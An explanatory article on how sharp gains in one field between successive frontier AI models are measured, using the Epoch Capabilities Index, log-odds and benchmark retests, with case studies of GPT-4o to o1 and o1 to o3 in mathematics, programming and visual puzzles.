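# Sharp jumps in a single domain between successive frontier AI models

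## What a jump in one domain is and how its size is measured

A domain jump is a gain in one field, between an AI model and its direct successor, that is much larger than the usual gain between releases. The models covered here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and code and can then answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their competitors release new ones every few months, and most do somewhat better than their predecessors at nearly everything. Occasionally one improves far more in a single field, such as competition mathematics or breaking into computer systems, while broad measures of ability appear to rise much less. Seven real or apparent jumps between 2024 and 2026 have enough published test results to check.

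An average over many fields can hide a large gain in one of them. Suppose a new model gains 1 unit over its predecessor in nine fields and 11 units in a tenth. Its average gain is (9 × 1 + 11) / 10 = 2 units, the same as if it had gained 2 units in every field. The average step, which is a model's gain over its predecessor on a measure that pools many fields, is therefore 2 units, while the domain jump is 11. The hidden step is the domain jump minus the average step, or 9 units. Averaging over more fields hides more of the jump. If there were a hundred fields and the other 99 each gained 1 unit, the average step would be 1.1 units.

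Real tests have no common unit like the one in this example. A gain of 20 percentage points in chemistry may be a different amount of progress from the same gain in hacking, so most of the work of measuring a hidden step is finding a scale that lets us compare the two.

### Why the size of a step matters

Developers learn about a model's dangers largely by testing it. Testing works best when each model is only slightly stronger than the one before, because new problems then appear first in a weak form. A developer whose model can carry out a third of a cyberattack has some warning, and some time to build defences, before a later model can carry out the whole attack. But if the skill jumps between two models, the first model to show the problem can already do serious harm.

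Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), includes "approximate continuity" among its five core assumptions. This means that AI capability will not make large, discontinuous jumps as long as its inputs (computing power and research effort) are continuous. The assumption still allows large steps between releases. A developer that multiplies its computing power between two models can release a much stronger successor without any break in the relationship between inputs and capability. Its testers then face much the same difficulty as they would after a discontinuous jump.

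Ability in one field can jump even when a general measure improves smoothly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* tracks the company's models by log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts held-out text or code. The figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to below 0.8, where powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerged. OpenAI says it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would appear at those levels.

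Safety commitments mostly concern single fields too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a developer names in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The developer then uses tests for those abilities when making decisions about development and release. An average over many fields is of little use for such decisions, or for a rule that limits how much more capable each model may be than the last.

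### The tests behind the numbers

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers first report many scores in a system card, the document that describes a model's capability and safety tests at release. Other scores come from outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

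Two common security tests are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) and cyber ranges. In a CTF, the solver must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the solver must carry an attack through many linked steps. *How good is Mythos?* quotes AISI's point that even expert CTFs test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. One AISI range has 32 steps. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step, independently of the rest, would finish the range about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore produce a large jump in the completion rate, and with it a large increase in the risk to a network's owner.

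The measured size of a jump also depends on how many tries each model gets. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is the success rate of single attempts. Suppose the old model solves a task once in 100 tries and the new one solves it once in 10. At pass@1, the gain is 9 percentage points. At pass@12, the old model succeeds about 11% of the time and the new one about 72%, a gain of about 60 points. Both measures appear in the data that Epoch AI compiled for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), where OpenAI's own CTF results are pass@12 and AISI's are pass@1.

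Attempts are one part of elicitation, which covers the tools, prompts, attempts and computing budget that a tester uses to draw out what a model can do. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* treats a score as the output of a function with four inputs: the model, its settings, the code that connects it to the test, and the scoring. Changing one of these inputs can change the score enormously. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments, in a set-up that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Under the standard test, which removes that reasoning after every move, the same model scored 62.7%, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. If the lower score had come from an earlier model, the difference would have counted as a very large jump in this domain.

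A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* estimates that benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. The true maximum can be well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the benchmark's 898 real software flaws permit the attack that the test demands. Saturation also makes it harder to measure the size of a jump at the top of the scale. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a wide confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

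### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single score for a model. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks behind it as 41. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and resembles item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Each model has one number, its capability C. Each benchmark has two: a difficulty D, on the same scale as C, and a slope a. Then:

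predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

The predicted score is 50% when a model's capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D, and higher when C exceeds D. The slope sets how quickly the score climbs around that midpoint. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35.

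A fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. It can place the benchmarks on one scale because some models took several of the same tests. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025.

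This example uses a slope of 0.2 to show how the curve affects an ordinary step in capability. Three successive models have capabilities of 140, 147 and 154, a gain of 7 points each time. One benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above the first model's capability, and the other's is 10 points below it.

| | First model (C = 140) | Second model (C = 147) | Third model (C = 154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard benchmark (D = 150) | 12% | 35% | 69% |
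| Easy benchmark (D = 130) | 88% | 97% | 99% |

Both rows show the same models and the same steps between them, but the top row looks like a breakthrough and the bottom row like stagnation. A reported rise from 35% to 69% on one benchmark is therefore not evidence of a domain jump unless we know where the benchmark was on its curve.

Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of the models that led the index at release. Models without long reasoning, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, gained about 6 points a year. Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought before they answer, have gained about 14 points a year since the first appeared in September 2024. At the faster rate, a step of 7 points is half a year's progress, and a successor released after three months should gain about 3.5 points.

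These rates depend on how one fits the trend lines. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the break in April 2024, with gains of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after. The acceleration has some support outside the index. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it in three of four measures, but not in an index built from WeirdML results. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects that the measures share a measurement artefact. Many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest, and Lewis calculates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. The change in benchmarks may therefore explain some of the acceleration.

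### Four yardsticks

Most system cards and headlines report jumps in percentage points. The weakness of this unit, as the table above shows, is that the same step is worth 34 points in one place and 2 in another. Some scores also determine a model's ECI more precisely than others. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this precision for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Under its simple model, a score of 50% determines an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points either way, and a score of 95% only to within 4.

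Log-odds correct for the squeeze at both ends of the scale. They are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures, so 50% is 0, 88% is about 2 and 12% is about −2. In the example, every 7-point step adds 0.2 × 7 = 1.4 log-odds on both the hard and the easy benchmark, so the odds of success rise about fourfold each time. The correction holds only between benchmarks of similar slope. A 7-point step adds about 1.5 log-odds on ARC-AGI and under 0.6 on WeirdML, so an ordinary step can look like a leap on a steep benchmark even in log-odds. The size of a jump also depends on the highest achievable score. A rise from 26% to 52% on ExploitGym is 1.1 log-odds if the maximum is 100%, and 1.8 if it is 65%. Near the maximum, a few answers can change the log-odds a lot. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds as much as going from 50% to 91%, although on a test of a few hundred tasks the difference may be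 only two or three answers.

Index points account for both slope and difficulty, because dividing a log-odds gain by the benchmark's slope gives the gain in C. But they are only as reliable as the statistical model behind them, which assumes that one number can represent an AI model's whole ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and chose it for simplicity. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaced the one number with four, for abstract puzzles, science, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. This version predicted left-out scores far better, by about 1,000 ± 33 on a standard cross-validation measure, but it had data for only 6% of the possible pairs and needed extra assumptions to reach a definite answer. A deeper objection, from *General capability*, is that calling two 7-point steps equal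 assumes that the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark, and other curves would give other intervals.

Any pooled score also depends on which tests it includes. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes its own index, scored it at 61 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66. A week later, after two revisions of the test set, both models scored 53, as TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports. Even when the tests stay the same, the uncertainty in the scores can exceed the gain from one model to the next. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.4 at 156.5, with a 90% interval from 154.6 to 158.4, and GPT-5.5, which followed seven weeks later, at 158.7, with an interval from 156.4 to 161.5. The gain is about 2 points, while each interval is about 4 or 5 points wide.

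The last of the four measures, months ahead of trend, is how much earlier a score arrived than the previous rate of progress predicted. It is easy to understand and needs no common unit between fields. Epoch AI used it for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it placed 7 months ahead in cybersecurity, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The result depends heavily on the estimated trend. A lead of 7 index points amounts to 6 months if progress is 14 points a year, but 14 months if it is 6 points a year. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, cut that to 4.7 months by February 2026, and then saw two new models exceed even the faster trend. A model one doubling ahead would have been eight months early by the first estimate and under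 five by the second. Scores also vary widely around the trend. Epoch's 90% band for the next leading model was about 8 index points wide in June 2026, or nearly seven months of progress. Finally, the measure compares a model with the whole field's trend, so it shows little about how much the model improved on its own predecessor, which may already have been ahead or behind.

### An index for one field

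A domain index is a version of the ECI that uses only benchmarks from one field. To calculate it, Epoch AI holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope at their values in the general index, then finds the capability C that best fits the model's scores in that field (*Domain-specific ECI*). Epoch requires at least two benchmarks in the field. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere.

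The general pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch refitted the whole index with 34 extra cyber benchmarks before analyzing that domain.

In the last stage, Epoch rescales every domain index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet again stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This rules out comparisons of long-run progress between fields. If models had improved twice as much in mathematics as in programming between those two releases, both indices would still show a rise of 20 points. A one-off jump remains visible after rescaling because it puts one model above the trend of neighbouring models. A lasting strength or weakness in a domain also remains visible. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models have mostly stood above their general ECI in software engineering and below it in mathematics. A domain jump is a sudden change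 in the gap between a domain index and the general ECI from one model to the next.

For a pair of models with both scores, the hidden step is the gain on the domain index minus the gain on the ECI, the general index. This somewhat understates jumps in mathematics and software engineering, because the ECI includes the same benchmarks and so rises too. A jump in cybersecurity barely affects the ECI, so the hidden step includes nearly all of it.

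### What to establish in each case

Whether a reported leap was a domain jump, and how much of it the average hid, depends on the gain in that domain, the average gain across domains, and the time between the two releases. The domain gain is measured on a domain index where one exists, and otherwise in percentage points and log-odds on benchmarks far from saturation. The average gain has to come from the same two models, since a comparison with an earlier or weaker model inflates the contrast. The time between releases shows how much progress the trend alone would have brought. If the trend is 14 points a year, a gain of 7 points is unremarkable after six months but large after six weeks.

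The last is whether the test conditions changed between the two scores, through more attempts, better tools, more compute or a rebuilt test. For example, OpenAI rebuilt its CTF set-up between o3 and GPT-5, and Epoch AI treats the results from before and after the change as two separate benchmarks.

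## From GPT-4o to o1 in competition mathematics and programming

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model, and published test scores for the full version, o1, which came out that December. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares both with GPT-4o, the company's main general-purpose model at the time. The new models did far better in competition mathematics and programming contests, but scored only a few points higher on a broad test of academic knowledge.

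The mathematics test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems in single attempts, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%. These figures come from a table in OpenAI's post. In the text of the post, OpenAI reports 12% for GPT-4o (1.8 problems out of 15 instead of 1.4) and does not explain the difference. The discrepancy makes little difference to the gain from GPT-4o to o1, which is 3.3 log-odds using the lower figure and 3.1 using the higher.

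Codeforces hosts live online contests in which people write programs to solve algorithmic problems. Each program has to pass a set of tests within time and memory limits. OpenAI simulated these contests, allowed ten submissions per problem, and estimated the rating each model would have earned among human contestants. GPT-4o reached 808 (11th percentile), o1-preview 1,258 (62nd) and o1 1,673 (89th). A contestant rated 400 points above another has odds of about ten to one of finishing ahead, so the 865-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds to odds of about 145 to one. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI used contests held after the models' training data ended and also checked that the problems had not leaked into that data.

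The broad test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law and history to physics. OpenAI also used MATH, an older collection of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The table shows single-attempt scores, except for the Codeforces ratings.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Gain from GPT-4o to o1, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
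| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 3.3 |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 2.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 | (different scale) |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 1.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 0.3 |

The odds of solving an AIME problem rose about 28-fold, a gain of 3.3 log-odds, while the odds of answering an MMLU question correctly rose by about a third. MMLU may understate the progress, since GPT-4o was already near the maximum score and some questions may be faulty. But even if the highest achievable score were 94%, the gain on MMLU would be only 0.7 log-odds, a fifth of the gain on AIME.

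### Reinforcement learning and more computation per answer

A language model first learns to imitate existing text by predicting the next word. A model trained this way can work through a long problem step by step, but its mistakes accumulate. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a model with a 2% chance of error at each step reaches the right answer to a 50-step problem only 36% of the time.

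OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning on its chains of thought. In outline, the model writes a solution, and the training process checks the final answer and adjusts the model to make successful reasoning more likely. OpenAI reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one fails. Understanding AI tested the models with stories about people moving marbles between jars. GPT-4o could keep track of up to about 50 moves, while o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini could keep track of up to 200.

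This kind of training needs an objective way to judge answers. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI focused on mathematics and programming because their problems have definite answers, and because software can often generate new problems along with an answer key. Doing this is much harder for tasks such as interpreting a poem.

OpenAI published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, one against the computing power used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computing power used for answering. Both horizontal axes are logarithmic, and accuracy rises smoothly along both, so each further multiplication of computing power brought a further gain. The smooth rise suggests that the jump between releases was large because OpenAI greatly increased both inputs in one go.

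The second graph also shows that the size of the jump depends on the test conditions. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for answer-time computation, and GPT-4o had no equivalent setting. Using more computation to generate 64 answers per problem and taking the most common one raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while the same method raised o1's from 74% to 83%. With 1,000 answers per problem and a learned scoring function to choose among them, o1 reached 93%. Extra computation in this form does not explain the jump alone, because it helped GPT-4o so little. But comparing o1's 93% with GPT-4o's 9.3% would add about 1.5 log-odds to the gain, because o1 had more attempts at each problem.

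Selection among many attempts had a large effect in programming too. OpenAI gave o1 further reinforcement learning on hard programming problems to produce a specialised system called o1-ioi. Its Codeforces rating was 1,807, which was 134 points higher than o1's. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that the rating rose to 2,214 when the system generated many candidate programs and chose the most promising ones to submit, a gain about three times as large as the one from the extra training.

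Models may also score well on AIME because they have memorised old exams, which are widely available online. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research tested this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* by comparing scores on problems from 1983 to 2024 with scores on the February 2025 exam, which took place after o1's release. Accuracy fell from 40% to 1% for Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model from Meta, but by only 7% for o1, the smallest drop among the five reasoning models in the study. Some of o1's drop may have occurred because the new exam was harder, so memorisation can explain little of its performance.

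### Physics, chemistry and biology

GPQA allows a closer comparison because it covers three subjects in the same format. Experts in physics, chemistry and biology wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got wrong. Non-experts had web access and spent over half an hour per question on average, but scored only 34% on the full set, compared with 25% for random guessing.

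GPT-4o scored almost the same in physics (59.5%) and biology (61.6%), but o1 reached 92.8% in physics and only 69.2% in biology. Physics started lower and ended higher, so it gained more whether the gain is measured in percentage points or log-odds. Chemistry started lower still, at 40.2%, and gained 24.5 points. In log-odds, its gain was 1.0, less than half the gain in physics.

The biology result rests on only 19 questions, compared with 93 in chemistry and 86 in physics, by Balachandran and colleagues' count. o1's gain in biology amounts to about one and a half questions, against 29 in physics. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, GPT-4o got 12 biology questions right, o1-preview 14 and o1 13. If we treat each subject's questions as a random sample and the two models' results as independent, the 95% margins on o1's gains are about 1.3 log-odds either way for biology, 0.9 for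 physics and 0.6 for chemistry. Assuming independence probably overstates the uncertainty, since both models answered the same questions. o1's gain in physics is still larger than in the other two subjects, but its true gain in biology could have been anywhere from negative to fairly large.

Outside tests support the ranking. Balachandran and colleagues found that all the reasoning models they tested scored over 25 points higher in physics than in chemistry or biology. The models also wrote longer chains of thought for chemistry questions, without becoming more accurate. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models, each from a different developer and not including o1, and found no significant difference between its results and the developers' published scores.

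Balachandran and colleagues suggest that many physics questions need a series of fairly simple mathematical steps, while chemistry and biology depend more on knowledge or on specialised steps, such as working out a chemical reaction. *Theoria* (2026) offers some indirect support. It describes a system that certifies an answer only if it can turn the reasoning into steps it can check. On a sample of 65 GPQA Diamond questions, the system certified answers to all 7 in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. The samples are small, but the results fit the idea that reasoning in physics is easier to check, and so easier to improve through reinforcement learning.

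This unevenness was already visible in models without o1's training. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers of models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other categories together, it raised the average only from 56.1% to 56.8%. In the team's own tests on MMLU, up to 95% of the benefit came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. This helps explain why MMLU scores rose so little between GPT-4o and o1, since most of the benchmark's subjects involve no calculation.

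The uneven gains have two explanations. OpenAI concentrated its training on problems with checkable answers, and step-by-step reasoning helps most with calculation and logic anyway. Either would produce large gains in mathematics and small ones in biology, so we cannot determine from o1's scores how much each contributed. However, the findings of Sprague and colleagues suggest that the choice of training problems was not the only cause.

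It is also unclear how much of the new ability was already latent in GPT-4o. Balachandran and colleagues gave GPT-4o five attempts at each GPQA question and counted a success if any of them was right. Its score came within 3.5 points of the best reasoning model's single-attempt average. They conclude that simpler training methods might have achieved similar results, but the small gap is weak evidence of latent ability. Random guessing among the four options would also give at least one right answer in five attempts on 76% of questions, and the best reasoning models averaged only 76–78%. On AIME, where guessing does not work, GPT-4o with five attempts remained far behind.

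### Smaller gains in practical programming and language

Performance in programming improved unevenly. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix real problems in existing software. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* reports that o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o on it, and that o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 projects that imitate ordinary software development, the corresponding gains were about 10 and 3 points. These improvements are useful, but they look modest beside the rise from the 11th to the 89th percentile on Codeforces.

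Contest problems are short and contain all the information a solver needs, while work on existing software depends on understanding many files at once. The test set-up may also have lowered the new models' scores. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files with tools, so it tested the models on SWE-bench Verified through an external program called Agentless.

o1-preview did not improve on GPT-4o at some tasks outside mathematics and programming. When OpenAI had human raters compare the two models' anonymous answers to difficult, open-ended requests, they strongly preferred o1-preview in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some language tasks. Understanding AI also found the o1 models no better than other leading models at reasoning about language. In one journalist's informal chess test, o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o. Given a position in which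 a pawn could take the opponent's queen, GPT-4o found the capture and o1-preview proposed an illegal move. This suggests that longer reasoning does not help when a model misunderstands the problem to begin with.

### How much the average moved

If we take MMLU as the average, o1 was a clear domain jump that barely showed in the average. The ECI, however, shows a large overall gain. Epoch AI scores the August 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129.1, o1-preview at 135.8 and o1 at 142.7. The total gain of 13.6 points took a little over four months, and would have taken about two years at the rate of non-reasoning models. It is well beyond the margin of error, since the 90% interval for GPT-4o ends at 130.7 and the one for o1 begins at 140.9. An earlier fit of the index, which Epoch AI used to study the acceleration of AI progress, puts the gain at 13.3 points.

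This gain is partly due to GPT-4o being a relatively weak starting point. Its August version stood about 3 points below Epoch's trend line for leading non-reasoning models. o1-preview was about 6 months ahead of that line, and o1 about 16 months ahead. Epoch fitted the line in hindsight, using models released up to February 2025.

The choice of tests in the index also contributed. LabIndex, a website that collects information about benchmarks, lists GPQA Diamond among the ECI's sources. About 90% of GPQA Diamond's questions are on physics or chemistry, and o1 scored 26.7 points higher than GPT-4o overall. If physics, chemistry and biology had counted equally, the difference would have been 21.8 points. Progress in mathematics can therefore raise a model's score on a science test, and on an index that combines many such tests.

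In OpenAI's results, accuracy on AIME rose by 30 points between o1-preview and o1 and the Codeforces rating rose by 415, while GPQA Diamond rose by only 4 points and MMLU fell by 1.5. Yet the ECI rose by 6.9 points, slightly more than it had between GPT-4o and o1-preview. This is also what one would expect if tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning strongly influence the index. The comparison is imperfect because Epoch scored the version of o1 released in December, whereas OpenAI had published its results in September.

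Benchmark slopes give a rough check on how evenly o1 improved across fields. At the slopes of WeirdML (0.08) and ARC-AGI (0.21), a gain of 13.6 index points should add between 1.1 and 2.9 log-odds. The physics gain of 2.2 is within this range, and the chemistry gain is just below it. The AIME gain is above the range, while the biology and MMLU gains are far below it. The index therefore overstates o1's progress in some fields and understates it in mathematics.

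The size of the hidden step is much harder to estimate because it depends on the slope assumed for AIME. With ARC-AGI's slope, AIME's gain of 3.3 log-odds would equal 16 index points, and the hidden step would be about 2 points. With WeirdML's slope, the gain would equal 42 points and the hidden step would be 28.

The rise in the average itself is more certain. By Lewis's figure, the newer benchmarks separate models 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. Dividing o1's entire ECI gain by 1.5 is a crude correction for this, but it still leaves 9 points, or nearly a year and a half of progress at the rate of non-reasoning models.

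## From o1 to o3 in research-level mathematics and visual puzzles

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. It scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no earlier model had exceeded 2%. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The version OpenAI released to the public on April 16, 2025 scored much lower in outside tests, with about 10% on FrontierMath and 53% on ARC-AGI-1.

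### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-1

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote original problems for it, in fields from number theory to algebraic geometry. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers in training. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and a program checks the answer.

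This method ignores the reasoning, so a model can earn the point with a lucky shortcut. The problems also vary a lot in difficulty. About a quarter resembled olympiad or undergraduate problems, and only another quarter resembled early research. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that many of the problems models solve may need fewer ideas than their authors expected. In that case, a higher score does not necessarily mean a model is closer to doing research.

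ARC-AGI-1 tests whether a model can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. François Chollet created the format in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, runs the tests. The puzzles require only basic knowledge that, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), children typically acquire before age four. Commercial models are tested on a "semi-private" set of 100 puzzles. According to *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, testing such a model means sending the puzzles to its developer's servers, and the organisers did not want to expose their fully private set.

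Both families of tests are now close to saturation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Epoch has since added 68 problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on these, with a budget of $300 per problem.

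### The announced scores and the retests

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) compared o3 with GPT-4o, which had scored 5%. But o3's direct predecessor, o1, had already reached 32%, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. The researcher Jeremy Berman had reached 53% by combining Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search program.

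| Test | Before o3 | o3 as announced, December 2024 | o3 as released, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (best earlier model) | 25.2% | about 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1, less computation | 32% (o1's best) | 75.7% | 41% (low setting) |
| ARC-AGI-1, more computation | 32% (o1's best) | 87.5% | 53% (medium setting) |

The ARC-AGI-1 scores announced for o3 are 1.9 and 2.7 log-odds above o1's. The released o3, at its medium setting, scored only 0.9 above o1. On FrontierMath, o3's gain over the best earlier model falls from 2.8 log-odds in the announced result to 1.7 for the released model.

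ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes the retest of the released model. At the medium setting, o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles. ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so the score of 53% may understate what the model could do with more time. At the high setting, o3 answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the puzzles that o3 finished tended to be easier, so the 82% overstates the model's ability.

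In its own FrontierMath tests, Epoch AI measured 10% for o3 and 15–19% for o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, according to Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025). In September 2025, the best model on Epoch's test was GPT-5 with 24.83%, still below the announced score, according to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026).

### Why the scores differed

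Part of the explanation is that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, as OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for chat and other products. That model could also process images, while the preview handled only text. Neither ARC Prize nor Epoch AI has published a test of both versions under the same conditions, so the effect of the change is unknown.

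Computing power and the number of attempts also differed, and the ARC-AGI-1 results show how much they mattered to the preview. OpenAI had o3 generate 6 samples per puzzle in one run and 1,024 in the other. ARC Prize's token counts (a token is a word or part of one) average about 56,000 per sample in both runs, so the extra computing power went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Making about 170 times as many attempts raised the score by 12 percentage points, or 0.8 log-odds. ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system chose its final answers.

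ARC Prize now estimates that the smaller run cost $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. OpenAI said that the released model would have less computing power available than the preview did.

OpenAI's chart showed two FrontierMath results for o3, the widely reported 25.2% and a lower one of 10% or less. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but the lower result was probably for single attempts. If so, the released model did about as well as the preview under ordinary conditions, and most of the apparent drop from preview to release came from the extra computation or attempts behind the 25.2% score.

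Epoch AI's possible causes for the gap include more computation, better software around the model and a different selection of problems. Epoch's own token limit may also have contributed. In November 2025 it raised the limit per problem tenfold, to a million tokens, because models were increasingly running into the old one. But o4-mini scored above 10% in April, under the old limit.

The selection of problems can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI may have used an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. A score of 10% on Epoch's set is 29 problems. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, the released model would have scored only about 16% on the smaller set, well short of 25%.

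Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These errors have little effect on the size of the jump because all the scores were low. If every faulty problem had been impossible to answer correctly, the announced gain would have been 3.1 log-odds instead of 2.8, and the released model's gain would have been 1.8 instead of 1.7.

Another difference for ARC-AGI-1 is training on the puzzles themselves. OpenAI trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's 400 public training puzzles. This was legitimate, because ARC Prize publishes them so that developers can teach their systems the format, but ARC Prize did not get to test a version without this training. OpenAI said that it did not directly train the released o3 on ARC puzzles, although the model had probably seen some of them online.

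The preview's two scores differ because one run made more attempts, but this does not explain why even the smaller run scored 1.0 log-odds above the released model's medium setting. The change of model, the special training and the computation per attempt could each have contributed, but we cannot separate their effects using the published results.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

The December announcement also started a dispute about FrontierMath's independence, which Fortune (2025) called "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and its contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing this without permission. Epoch first acknowledged the funding on the day of the o3 announcement, in a footnote to its paper. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not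 known about OpenAI's funding.

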